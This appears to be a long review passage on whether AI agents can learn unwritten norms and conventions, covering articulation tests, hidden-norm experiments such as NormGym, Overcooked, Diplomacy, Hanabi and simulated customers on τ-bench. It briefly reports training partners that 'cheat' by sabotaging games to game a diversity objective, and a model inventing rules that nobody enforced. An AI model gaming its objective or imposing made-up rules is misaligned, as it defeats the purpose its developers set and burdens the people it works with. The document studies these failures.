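Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, look for concepts that one model cannot get across to another, however good the wording. Their method works like a guessing game:

1. One model, the sender, receives a written prompt for a concept, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. It labels a set of texts "yes" or "no" accordingly.
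2. A second model, the receiver, sees the texts and their labels but not the prompt. It writes a prompt of its own that would have produced the same labels.
3. The sender labels some new texts twice, once with the original prompt and once with the receiver's.
4. The researchers measure how much the two sets of labels have in common.

The test measures the mutual information between the original labels and the labels that the receiver's prompt produces. If half of the new texts should be labeled "yes" and the prompt reproduces every label, it recovers one bit per text. If it reproduces 80% of them, with errors equally common in both directions, it recovers 0.28 bits, and at 50% it recovers nothing. The test compares labels instead of prompts because a receiver can write something that sounds like the original rule without being able to apply it. A search procedure first looks for the best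 wording, so that a clumsy prompt doesn't count as a failure.

The researchers tried this with 1,270 concepts from fields such as humour, peer review and news, using pairs drawn from 14 models with between 1.2 and 73 billion parameters. For each concept, they plotted the result against the models' general ability and checked whether the curve was still rising. The benchmark was how well models passed on simple rules that a program can check, such as whether a text contains a question mark. Models already passed on 321 of the concepts as well as they did these rules, and results for another 884 were still improving with the most capable models. Results for the remaining 65 levelled off below the benchmark. Tripling the number of labelled texts from 30 to 90 didn't help, and neither did using GPT-5.6, which is far more capable than any of the 14 models.

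These 65 concepts concern identity and social groups more often than the rest do. Examples are a comic voice or a community's in-jokes. Spangher and colleagues connect this with Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge. This is only a tendency, since 15 of the 65 concepts (about 23%) belong in that category and another 15% depend on other things outside the text.

In a side experiment, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters recovered more information on the 65 concepts that levelled off (0.076 bits) than on the whole set (0.043 bits), so levelling off doesn't mean that a concept does worse than all the others. With an even split between "yes" and "no", those figures correspond to matching roughly 66% and 62% of the labels. Models pass on many concepts in the whole set rather badly, but better models don't seem to help with the 65.

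People do better on many of them. The researchers found published measurements of human agreement for 37 of the 65 concepts, and people agreed moderately or highly on 28 of those 37, or 76%. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, trained annotators scored 0.72 when judging whom a dark-humour meme targets, but people scored only 0.19 when judging the originality of a joke's premise.

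Annotators trained for a task had some of the concept explained to them, and nobody in those studies had to guess a rule from 30 labelled texts. The 76% therefore shows that many of the difficult concepts are real and that people can share them, but not that people would have won the guessing game. Conversely, people agreed poorly on 53% of 679 concepts that models passed on well or increasingly well.

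Each model labelled the 65 concepts as consistently as it labelled the others, but the largest models agreed with one another least on these 65. Apparently each model applies its own stable standard for, say, a comic voice. By contrast, models tend to make the same mistakes about everyday norms, such as those on reading in church. Testing an agent with a second simulator might therefore reveal little about everyday norms but quite a lot about a community's in-jokes.

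Spangher and colleagues point out that a judge model and an agent are also a sender and a receiver, since the agent has to learn the judge's criteria from its scores. A concept that doesn't get across in the guessing game may not get across in training either. However, the measurement used no human labels, so a pair of models can score well with a rule that people would consider wrong. The grouping of individual concepts is also somewhat unstable. When the researchers resampled their data, 163 of the 1,270 concepts had less than a 60% chance of ending up in the same group.

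Most importantly, the receiver has to put the rule into words, so the game is a good test of what models can articulate but a poor test of their tacit knowledge. The researchers tried to avoid this problem by letting the receiver include examples in its prompt, but the receiver did even worse. An agent in training, however, needs neither a rule nor examples, because the rewards change its parameters directly.

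### Judgements that written criteria miss

The companion paper, *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026), examines what a model can learn in this more direct way when people teach it. It collects 317 million human judgements of 2.8 million texts, ranging from upvotes for short stories to the acceptance of scientific papers. Some of these judgements, such as moderators' decisions to remove posts from Reddit forums, are very close to norm enforcement.

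Each of the 42 tasks is to predict which texts people favoured. The researchers compared three predictors. The first uses only what a program can check, such as whether a software change passes its tests. The second adds a language model's scores of the texts on written criteria, such as whether a story reads smoothly aloud. The third learns directly from the texts and people's choices. If the third predicts better than the second, it has learned something the criteria leave out.

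To express the difference as a share, the researchers use the probability that a predictor ranks a favoured text above one that people passed over. Guessing gives 0.5. For upvotes on a Reddit forum for short stories, the written criteria reached 0.665 and the model that learned from choices reached 0.792. The criteria therefore captured

(0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5) ≈ 57%

of what the better predictor could detect. In programming, mathematics, journalism and law, this share was generally at least 85%. In humour, creative writing and peer review, it was between 61% and 85%, with some individual tasks lower. Humour did better than the researchers expected. On a forum for jokes, criteria such as misdirection captured about 85%.

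The gap tended to be wider where more people took part in a judgement (rank correlation 0.46 across 28 tasks), as one would expect if groups develop standards that their members can't fully state. When the second and third predictors disagreed about which paper in a group would be highly cited, the one that had learned from choices was right 4.4 times as often as the other.

Tacit knowledge is a plausible explanation for the gap, but Spangher and colleagues are careful not to claim it. They tested other explanations, such as missed criteria or a judge model that was too weak, and found that these didn't account for the gap. That doesn't establish that tacit knowledge does. A preference is also not the same as a norm, because writing a dull story doesn't break a rule.

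Still, the third predictor, a model with only 8 billion parameters, learned distinctions from human choices that a long list of criteria had missed. This weakens the version of the premise in which language models can't learn unwritten standards. If a simulated partner lacks such a standard, its training may have contained too little evidence of how people react. The result is a problem for judge models that use a rubric, though, because the rubric may leave out the part of a standard that people can't state.

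Learning from choices requires a record of them, and a decision to ignore something usually leaves none. Collins and Thorne describe a case from physics in which Collins sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper arguing that the standard type of detector was unsuitable. The paper was by a physics professor, and one recipient praised its text, equations and figures, but the group recognised it as fringe science and decided not to study it. They had never heard of the journal or the author, whose circle mainly cited one another. Attacks on relativity of this kind were also long out of date, and something about the style was wrong.

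According to Collins and Thorne, physicists learn to make such judgements during their training, mostly in small groups of experts whose conversations are closed to language models. Physicists also take some outlandish ideas seriously enough to consider them. When Joe Weber announced that his detectors were vastly more sensitive than anyone had believed, other physicists gave the idea a hearing. It helps if the person behind a wild idea has earned the community's respect.

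This is convincing evidence about physicists but weaker evidence about models, because Collins and Thorne don't report giving the paper to a model and asking whether it was worth reading. Several of the physicists' reasons leave traces in writing. A model with a search engine could find that a journal is obscure, that an author has published little of note, or that a group of authors cite only one another. Collins and Thorne concede that models might arrive at similar criteria from written sources alone. They also think a model that listened in on the physicists might pick up much of what Collins learned in 45 years among them.

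### Learning an unfamiliar norm

Researchers can measure normative competence by testing models on invented norms, which the models cannot recall from training. For example, no model has read that people in green shirts must leave a certain café by the bottom door, so a model that follows this rule must have worked it out.

*NormGym* places a newcomer on a small grid laid out as a café, with five to nine other figures. The newcomer has an errand, such as going to the counter and then leaving by a particular door. The community enforces one of 50 hidden norms, like queuing in a zigzag or moving only on even-numbered turns. The newcomer can break the norm, but anyone who does gets a red X for one step, which everyone can see.

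The newcomer has 200 steps to watch, act and write down what it thinks the norm is. It then uses the last version of what it wrote in a series of tests, some in the same café and some in a new setting such as a bank or a library. It passes only if it completes the errand without violating the norm. It can't pass by accident, because the shortest route to the goal always violates the norm.

| | Same layout | New layout |
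|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| People, best result for each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% |

Four smaller models all scored below 5%. Claude Opus 5 completed 95.7% of its goals, so the errands themselves were not the problem. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its success rate rose from 44.0% to 90.7%, so most of its failures came from not knowing the norm.

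The human figure of 88% counts only the best result for each norm. Fifty people tried two norms each from a selection of 25, so about four people tried each norm. The researchers wanted to make sure the task was solvable, and it is. An average person may have done considerably worse, so the study doesn't establish how far the models are from ordinary human performance.

Wynn and colleagues built a community that is closer to a conversation, and its sanctions are harder to interpret. A newcomer discusses difficult exam questions with two other agents, whose reasoning would help it find the answers. The others share their reasoning only if the newcomer's message follows a hidden norm. Otherwise they reply "No response." There are 48 norms, such as including a musical note, starting with the made-up word "gramblix", or writing "drendal" instead of "and".

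The researchers first gave the newcomer only a memory of its last ten discussions. It rarely followed the norm, even when a much stronger Claude Sonnet model took its place, and its accuracy on the questions stayed below 30%. They then added a "normative module", a separate step in which a model compares the newcomer's draft with the other agents' messages and edits it to fit in. This helped a lot, but not with every norm. The edited messages contained a required symbol or phrase about 61% of the time, but met requirements for an exact count, such as using the word "true" exactly twice, only 17% of the time, probably more because of difficulty with counting than a lack of social competence.

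*NormGym* asks the model to state its idea of the norm at every step, which reveals that there is one. In the other experiment, the newcomer with only a memory got no such hint. It was told only to find constructive ways of reviving the discussion if the others were unwilling to engage. It might have failed because it couldn't identify the norm, or because it never suspected that the silence had to do with the form of its messages. A new employee gets no hint either, but has belonged to enough groups to expect unwritten rules. Developers could perhaps partly make up for an agent's lack of such experience by telling it to look for these rules.

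### Telling norms from habits

Once the newcomer pays attention to how others write, it copies their personal quirks as well as the norm. In one community, the norm was to include a lightning bolt. The model's description of the norm included the lightning bolt, but also listed a star, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish" as requirements, which were only habits of individual members.

The design explains some of this copying. The simplest module is given only the other agents' writing and told to match it, so it can hardly distinguish a norm from a habit. But Wynn and colleagues also built modules that compare accepted messages with rejected ones, and these copied fewer habits, though still many.

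The researchers then made copying a disadvantage by limiting messages to 200 words and giving the other agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. Most versions kept copying, though a newcomer that understood what the others were enforcing would have skipped the sonnet. Both their accuracy and their compliance with the real norm fell steeply. With Gemma 4 31B, the best of the models inside the modules, both fell by more than half. Young children also copy pointless actions from adults, apparently because they take the actions for norms, but Wynn and colleagues cite research in which preschoolers did so less when copying put them at a disadvantage.

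*NormGym* reports more favourable results. It took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had mastered and gave all the other figures an extra habit that nobody enforced, such as pausing after every move. The model still succeeded every time on six of the eight. On one of the others, which prohibited leaving by the bottom door, it interpreted the pauses as a rule about queueing and giving way. However, the model had already found these norms easy, and a red X is a much clearer signal than a refusal to answer.

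Even the best model in *NormGym*, Claude Opus 5, invented rules. Of the separate rules in its final descriptions, 43% were neither stated nor implied by the norm. An invented rule may cause only a detour on a grid, but an agent in a team chat that mistakes one colleague's habits for team policy could become quite irritating, and its colleagues might never tell it why.

### Learning from other people's mistakes

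In *NormGym*, the agents mainly revised their ideas after their own violations, while the human participants said they had relied mostly on watching others, or on both sources equally. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol maintained from step 40 to step 96 that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups, even though other agents broke this supposed rule 173 times in that period without receiving a red X. The model dropped the idea only when it received a red X itself.

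The model's limited memory may explain part of this, since it could look back only ten steps, apart from a few earlier sanctions. But 173 moves in 56 steps is about three per step, so about 30 counterexamples should still have been in view at any time. The prompts may also have contributed. According to *NormGym*'s appendix, they describe the newcomer's own sanctions in words and show those of other agents with a mark in the picture. A model that reads text more reliably than images would learn more from its own mistakes for that reason alone.

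Training helped a little. The researchers trained a small, 4-billion-parameter model on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. Before training, it never succeeded. Practice in choosing permissible actions raised its success rate to 2.0%, practice in judging whether other agents' actions were permissible didn't raise it at all, and both together raised it to 13.7% (7 of 51 test episodes). The trained model still hardly revised its ideas after watching others. A larger model might benefit more, but the researchers didn't train one.

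The invented norms in both experiments are very different from those in real communities. Real norms are harder to learn in that sanctions are often late, ambiguous or inconsistent, but easier in that most resemble norms a newcomer already knows. A model that can't discover the rule that people queue in a zigzag might still guess correctly that a new team dislikes being interrupted.

These experiments isolate how well the agent learns from its partners' reactions. In both communities, fixed rules decided when to sanction, so the partners never overlooked a violation or thanked the newcomer for one, yet the agents still learned poorly. A simulated partner that reacted exactly as a person would could therefore remove one cause of circularity and still leave an agent that learns little unless somebody corrects it directly.

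## Conventions in cooperative games, where they can be measured

In a cooperative game, researchers can measure how much an agent loses by getting a convention wrong. They train the agent with one kind of partner, pair it with another and count the points. The loss is hard to measure in ordinary conversation, which has no score. Most of the agents in these experiments are small networks or hand-written programs, not language models, but they face a similar problem because they also learn to cooperate from partners that aren't people.

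### Overcooked

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it, which earns them 20 points. One of the game's five kitchens is a ring, where the cooks bump into each other if they walk in opposite directions. Either direction works as long as both cooks use it, just as driving on either side of the road works as long as everyone uses the same side.

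An opponent's mistake only helps the agent in a competitive game such as chess, but in a cooperative game, a partner's mistake, or just an unfamiliar habit, lowers both players' scores. Carroll and colleagues give the example of an agent that picks a branch worth 8 points, assuming its partner will continue in the best way, but the partner does something else and both get 1.

They trained agents in three ways. Some learned by self-play. Others practised within a population of three agents, in which altered copies of the best agent replaced the worst. The rest practised with a behavioural clone, a model that copies recorded human moves. For each kitchen, the researchers had 12 to 17 recorded games between two people. They trained the practice clone on half of these games and used the other half to train a second clone, which stood in for a person in tests.

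The self-play agents did extremely well with copies of themselves, but with the test clone they struggled to match an agent that only imitated people. The agent that had practised with a clone did much better. In one kitchen, the self-play agents used only the top pot. When their partner started filling the bottom one, they stood waiting for somebody to deliver the soup from the top.

The researchers then recruited 60 people, each of whom played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. The clone-trained agent earned more than both other agents in three kitchens and about as much as the better of them in the remaining two. Overall, its advantage was statistically significant over self-play (*p* = 0.01) and over the population (*p* < 0.01). But this analysis leaves out 41 games, including many in which people mostly watched the agent or got in its way. With those games included, the advantage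 over self-play was not quite significant (*p* = 0.06).

The difference was smaller with people than with the test clone, probably because people adapt. For example, self-play agents kept taking one route to the delivery counter even when someone was standing in it, and people learned to stay out of the way. The clone couldn't learn this, so the simulated test made self-play look worse than it was. Simulated partners can evidently make agents look either better or worse than they are.

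Practising with the clone helped less in the two kitchens where it imitated people poorly. The researchers also tried an agent that planned its moves around the practice clone's predictions. This agent often got stuck in a loop and scored almost nothing when paired with the test clone, which was built from other games by the same kind of players.

Carroll and colleagues consider whether their results could instead arise because clones behave erratically and practice with any erratic partner makes an agent more robust. They think this unlikely because the agents from the population should also have been robust, yet they did no better than self-play. But the population had only three agents, all with the same design, so it was not very varied and this is a rather weak test.

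### Practice with many conventions

Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023) found in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* that an agent can cooperate well with people without any human data, as long as its practice partners differ enough. Their method, CoMeDi, adds one partner at a time. Each new partner has to score well with a copy of itself and badly with the earlier partners. Two cooks who take different routes but divide the work the same way would score well together, so the second would add nothing new.

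Used alone, this rule rewards a kind of cheating. A new partner can begin by putting a plate in an odd place. If the other cook picks it up, it must be a copy, and they cooperate. If not, the new partner ruins the game, and the two then look as if they had different conventions. To prevent this, CoMeDi starts some practice games with a mixture of moves from both kinds of pairing and then switches to a pair of copies without warning. A partner that ruins such a game loses its own points. The full objective for a new partner *n* and the most compatible earlier partner *m* is to maximise

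*J*(*n*, *n*) − *α J*(*n*, *m*) + *β J*<sub>mixed</sub>(*n*, *m*),

where *J* is the average score and *α* and *β* are weights. In a simple test game in which two players have to meet on a balance beam, partners trained without the last term stepped off the beam in 16% of games with an earlier partner. With a moderate weight on that term, they never did.

A final agent then learned from all eight conventions the method produced for the ring-shaped kitchen. With 25 people as partners, it scored 3.68 on average, compared with 2.08 for an agent trained by self-play and 2.48 for one trained on different conventions without the safeguard against cheating. People paired with an expert human partner scored 3.25.

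Twenty of the 25 people mostly followed the same convention as the self-play agent, so self-play had happened to find the most popular one. But nobody followed it all the time, and the self-play agent coped badly when people departed from it, whereas CoMeDi's agent had practised for such departures. This counts against the strong version of the circularity argument, at least in the kitchen game, because an agent can learn to cooperate with people without seeing human reactions if its simulated partners together cover most of what people do.

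A kitchen offers only a few sensible ways to divide the work, and a search can find them from the layout alone. Language is different because agents free to invent their own signals would almost certainly not end up speaking English, as Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*.

### Staying close to human play in Diplomacy

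Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They reveal their orders simultaneously, and a unit can support another player's attack, so winning without cooperation is very hard. In the no-press variant, players can't talk and have to show their intentions through their moves.

An earlier agent, DORA, learned by self-play without human data. It was superhuman in a two-player version of the game but did poorly in the full game with anyone except its own copies. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore added a penalty for departing from human habits. Their agent maximises

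*u*(*π*) − *λ D*<sub>KL</sub>(*π* ‖ *τ*),

where *u* is the expected score, *π* gives the probabilities of the agent's moves and *τ* gives those of a behavioural clone. *D*<sub>KL</sub>, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two differ, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. When the other players' behaviour is fixed, the best solution gives each move *a* a probability proportional to

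*τ*(*a*) · exp(*Q*(*a*) / *λ*),

where *Q*(*a*) is the expected score after that move.

If two moves are equally good, the second factor is the same for both, and the agent chooses between them as often as people do. It therefore adopts human conventions exactly where the rules leave the choice open. If people chose the first of two moves 90% of the time, but the second were worth 0.05 more, the agent would choose the second about 15% of the time with *λ* = 0.1 and about 94% of the time with *λ* = 0.01.

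The finished agent, Diplodocus, treats the other players as a mixture of types, some closer to human habits than others, and plays with a low *λ* itself. Bakhtin and colleagues entered two versions in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, who didn't know which player was the agent. Scores are shares of a game's total, so the average is one seventh, or 14.3%. The two versions scored 27% and 26%, an agent trained to play well against a plain clone scored 23%, and DORA scored 13%. The standard errors were 3 to 4 percentage points, so the top three scores are too close to separate, but both versions of Diplodocus were clearly ahead of DORA.

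Bakhtin and colleagues also trained an agent that began as a clone of human players and then practised by self-play without the penalty. It drifted away from human play as training went on. In games among a mixed group of agents, it scored 15%, while the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%. Agents built on language models could drift in the same way, since they also begin with human material and then practise with models.

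Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) later used this method to build test partners in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*. They trained clones on 147,621 games of the card game Hanabi from an online platform. Because these clones played badly in positions that the records didn't cover, the researchers improved them through self-play, with a penalty for departing from the original clone. Anyone can now test an agent in 1,000 games with the improved clones, but only through a server, so that nobody can train against them.

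To check that the stand-ins play like people, Dizdarević and colleagues measured how well the stand-ins cooperate with the plain clones, how well they predict recorded moves, and whether they give and use hints about as much as people do. These checks are reasonable, but all rely on records or other models, so a stand-in could pass them and still mishandle a rare situation that matters to a human partner.

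### Hanabi and the convention gap

In two-player Hanabi, each player holds five cards facing outward and can see only the partner's cards. Together, the players build a stack in each of five colours, from 1 up to 5. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or spends a token to give a hint. A hint identifies every card of one colour or number in the partner's hand. If a player plays a card that doesn't fit, the team loses one of its three lives. A perfect game scores 25.

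Players who know each other's conventions can convey a lot with one hint. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a player who learns that a card is green. If the players have agreed to name a colour only when the card is playable, "green" also means "play this". Agents trained by self-play invent stranger codes. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that used "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable. The best such agents average more than 24 points with each other, but people can't understand them.

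Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, published in September 2026, propose a way to measure this extra meaning. For every card that somebody plays, they calculate the probability that it would fail if hints meant only what they literally say. They then subtract how often the cards really failed:

convention gap = (1/*N*) Σ *p<sub>i</sub>* − (1/*N*) Σ *y<sub>i</sub>*.

Here *N* is the number of cards played, *p<sub>i</sub>* is the literal probability of failure for card *i*, and *y<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the card failed and 0 if it didn't.

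In the worked example, a player knows from hints that a card is red or blue and numbered from 2 to 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3, so only a red 2 or a blue 4 would fit. In each color, the deck has two copies of each 2, 3 and 4 and one 5. Besides the cards in the stacks, the player can see a red 2, a red 3, a red 4 and a blue 3. That leaves eight possible cards: one each of red 2, 3, 4 and 5, one blue 2, two blue 4s and one blue 5. Three of the eight fit, so the literal probability of failure is 5/8, or 62.5%. If people in such positions failed only 10% of the time, the gap would be 52.5 percentage points.

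Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap approaches zero over many games under three conditions:

- The shuffle is fair.
- The partner's choices depend on the hidden cards only through their literal results, such as which cards a hint points out.
- The player acts only on what both players did and what the player could see.

If the shuffle is fair and nobody has inside information, a lasting gap means the partner's choices revealed something beyond their literal content. In a check of about two million simulated plays with partners that met the conditions, the gap was −0.01 percentage points.

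A gap doesn't prove that the players share a convention, because a partner who tends to hint at playable cards also produces a gap. A cautious player who plays only cards that are certain to fit has a gap of zero with any partner, so a gap of zero doesn't prove that the partner revealed nothing.

| Players | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Gap (percentage points) | Gap on uncertain cards |
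|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human pairs | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 | +45.2 |
| People with an AI partner | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 | +25.2 |
| AI pairs | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 | −3.5 |

The AI pairs were programs that followed fixed lists of rules, and 82% of the cards they played were certain to fit, so their result is weak evidence about agents that learn. The first two rows also don't isolate the effect of the partner, because the human pairs were regulars on an online platform, while the people with AI partners took part in a 2017 study.

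A comparison within the 2017 study is fairer. Participants played each game with one of three programs, assigned at random. Full chose its hints to prompt particular actions from the person, while Outer only supplied missing information. People took similar risks with both programs, and their predicted failure rates were 38.5% with Full and 40.6% with Outer. But they actually failed 14.4% of the time with Full and 34.4% with Outer. The gap between predicted and actual failure rates was larger with Full for all 22 people who had played at least three games with each program.

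People can also rely on a convention their partner doesn't share. When human pairs played cards that no hint had pointed out, the hints' literal meaning predicted that 68.5% of the plays would fail, but only 22.3% did. When people played such cards with an AI partner, the predicted failure rate was 72.2% and the actual rate was 84.3%. Perhaps they read too much into the program's hints, and so did worse than if they had taken them literally.

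Fukushima and colleagues also paired five configurations of language models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with a new version of Full. Full's own plays had a gap of between 11.8 and 37.8 percentage points, so the models' hints did convey extra information. The models themselves took few risks. Of the 158 cards that GPT-5.4 played in 50 games, only six were uncertain, too few to tell whether it interpreted Full's hints correctly. A smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini without step-by-step reasoning, played 56 uncertain cards, and 76.8% of them failed, compared with a predicted 71.9%. It seems to have gained no extra information from the hints. This was a small experiment with one prompt and shortened games, and OpenAI has since released much stronger models.

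### Off-belief learning

The off-belief learning of Hu and colleagues prevents agents from inventing arbitrary codes. An agent in training interprets its partner's past moves as if they came from a fixed policy, *π*<sub>0</sub>, but assumes that both players will use the new policy, *π*<sub>1</sub>, from now on. If *h* is what the player has seen and *d* is a possible arrangement of the cards, the value of the position is

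*V*(*h*) = Σ<sub>*d*</sub> *P*(*d* | *h*, *π*<sub>0</sub>) · *V*<sup>*π*<sub>1</sub></sup>(*d*).

The first factor is the probability of the arrangement if *π*<sub>0</sub> had produced all the past moves. The second is the expected score from there if both players use *π*<sub>1</sub>.

At level 1, *π*<sub>0</sub> chooses moves at random. A random player is as likely to say "green" about a useless card as about a playable one, so the hint means only that the card is green. Giving useful hints still helps, because the partner will act sensibly on the facts. Level 1 agents score 20.92 on average with each other, which shows how well two players can do with almost no conventions.

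Level 2 uses level 1 as its *π*<sub>0</sub>, level 3 uses level 2, and so on. A level 2 agent can therefore infer that a partner who passes up an apparently good move has probably seen a reason to avoid it. Hu and colleagues prove that each level has exactly one solution for a given starting policy, so two separately trained agents should end up with the same conventions, which self-play does not guarantee.

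Fukushima and colleagues measured the convention gap for pairs of agents at five levels, with one trained model per level. The gap at levels 1 to 5 was 1.6, 12.4, 16.9, 19.9 and 21.7 percentage points. Agents at the higher levels played riskier cards but failed less often than those at level 1. The agents had no human games to learn from, but they worked out how to convey more with a hint than its literal content, which fits the earlier point that computation can bring out structure without new data.

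### A convention that agents did not work out

The follow-up study, *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026), compares the five levels with human pairs. Level 5 agents averaged 24.16 points with each other, while human pairs averaged 18.52. But the human pairs had the larger convention gap, at 26.2 percentage points compared with 21.7.

The most common convention among both people and level 5 agents is to play a card as soon as the partner names its colour. If the hint is taken literally, this is reckless, because the colour doesn't reveal the number. When level 5 agents do it, the predicted failure rate is 41.1% and the actual rate is 0.8%. The gap is almost the same for people.

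People and Level 5 agents differ most in what Fukushima and Puphal call indirect reference, where a player hints about one card to get their partner to play another. In the clearest cases, a person played a card that no hint had pointed out, straight after a colour hint about a different card. If the hints had meant only what they literally said, 69.6% of these plays should have failed, but only 5.7% did. Level 5 agents rarely respond to a hint in this way, and they gain little when they do. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that the training method can't easily produce the convention, because each level interprets hints as the level below would have meant them, and no lower level uses a hint about one card to mean another.

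The human players didn't work it out during the game either. Their community publishes a system of conventions and teaches it to newcomers. Indirect reference is therefore an explicit norm, and a language model may well have read about it. The study provides no direct evidence about tacit norms or casual Hanabi players. It does show that agents can get excellent scores with each other without learning one of a community's most useful signals, and that you couldn't tell from those scores that the signal was missing.

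The size of a gap doesn't show how much a convention is worth, though. When Fukushima and Puphal stopped level 5 agents from playing a card immediately after a colour hint, the average score fell by only about 2 points, because the agents often played the card a turn later. When they stopped the agents from ever playing a card known only by colour, it fell by almost 6. They also blocked eight of the agents' conventions. The losses from blocking each one separately added up to 0.77 points, but blocking all eight together lowered the score by 1.84, possibly because an agent can make up for one missing convention but not for several at once.

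### What a behavioural clone keeps

If a community's conventions can't be derived from the rules, the obvious way to learn them is from records of its games. In an appendix, Fukushima and Puphal tested how much a behavioural clone learns this way. They trained one clone on 1,700 human games and another on the same number of games between level 5 agents. They registered their predictions beforehand.

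Neither clone could play sensibly with a copy of itself, and the human clone scored zero in every such game. So the researchers paired each clone with a level 5 agent for 500 games and measured only the clone's plays. The human clone had learned the most common convention very well. When it played its newest card straight after a colour hint, its gap was 59.9 percentage points, slightly above level 5's 56.8. It did far worse in the situations where people differ most from the agents.

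| Card played | Gap for human pairs | Gap for level 5 pairs | Gap for the human clone with a level 5 partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a colour hint about another card | +61.3 | +13.7 | −5.7 |
| After a number hint about another card | +41.1 | +10.3 | −8.1 |
| Newest card, never hinted | +48.8 | +23.5 | −32.0 |
| Older card, never hinted | +43.2 | +18.3 | −17.6 |

When the clone played its newest card without a hint, the play failed 95.5% of the time. Fukushima and Puphal conclude that the clone had copied the play but not when people make it. They attribute this to how rarely such plays appear in the data. By a rough estimate, 1,700 games contain about 13,000 cards played straight after a colour hint about them, but only about 440 played after a colour hint about another card. The clone of level 5 had no more data yet kept most of its source's pattern, so the method can work with 1,700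 games.

Another possible explanation is that the human clone learned some of the convention but misapplied it with this partner. Level 5 agents hardly use indirect reference, so their hints would mislead a partner who expects it. Human players with AI partners also failed more often than the literal prediction on cards that no hint had pointed out. The level 5 clone did better with the same partner, with a gap of +2.6 percentage points on newest cards without a hint, but it had learned from level 5 agents. Pairing the human clone with experienced people would better test whether it learned the convention.

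If rarity is the cause, a user simulator trained on interaction logs may reproduce everyday politeness but mishandle rare events, such as a colleague announcing a death in the family. If the partner is the cause, even an accurate simulator could look incompetent when developers test it with an agent that doesn't share its norms.

More data may help with the first problem. As the number of games between level 5 agents rose from 1,858 to 20,000, the correlation between the clone's pattern of gaps and its source's rose from 0.84 to 0.97. The stand-ins built by Dizdarević and colleagues were trained on far more human games, and then trained further through play, so they may have kept indirect reference, but Fukushima and Puphal didn't measure them.

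## Simulated users compared with human users on the same tasks

Customer service conversations can be roughly scored by whether the agent completes the task, such as changing the right booking. Researchers can give a person and a simulated user the same task with the same agent, then compare what each writes and how often the agent succeeds. Most such comparisons find that simulated users are more polite, forthcoming and patient than people, but some simulators built on newer models argue with the agent more than people do.

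### A customer-service test with 451 people

Much of the evidence comes from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent works for an airline or an online shop. Normally a language model plays the customer, following a written instruction that the agent doesn't see, such as to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches. The agent can look up and change records in a database, and it has to follow the company's policies. At the end, a program checks whether the database is in the right state.

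*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) replaced that model with people. (The first author, Xuhui Zhou, also led the work on SOTOPIA.) The study recruited 451 people in the United States, and three separate groups worked through all 165 tasks. Then 31 language models played the same customers. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout. After each conversation, the participants filled in a questionnaire about the agent, and the models rated the same conversations.

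The researchers combine the results in the User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100 and is the average of six scores:

- Communication style covers politeness and the length of messages, among other things.
- Information pattern measures how much customers reveal and how early.
- Clarification counts questions, hedging and pushback such as "are you sure?"
- Error reaction counts annoyance, accusations and changes of plan.
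- Outcomes compares the agent's success rates with simulated and human customers on tasks of similar difficulty.
- Ratings compares the models' answers to the questionnaire with people's.

The first four use the Sørensen–Dice coefficient. If a behaviour has the value *M* for the model and *H* for people, the score is

Dice = 100 × 2 min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*).

For example, GPT-4o used a polite word such as "please" or "sorry" in 49.0% of its messages, and people did so in 15.3%. The score for politeness is therefore 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3) = 47.6. GPT-4o scored only 6.7 on messages of three words or fewer, which made up 1.0% of its messages and 29.0% of people's. The score doesn't show the direction of an error, so a simulator that used polite words in only 4.8% of its messages would also score about 48.

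| | Style | Information | Clarification | Error reaction | Outcomes | Ratings | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People compared with other people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 91.9 | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.6 | 88.9 | 68.2 | 76.9 | 88.9 | 73.7 | 74.7 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 71.2 |
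| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.1 | 67.1 | 48.9 | 45.3 | 89.9 | 75.1 | 61.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 91.9 | 72.7 | 60.3 |

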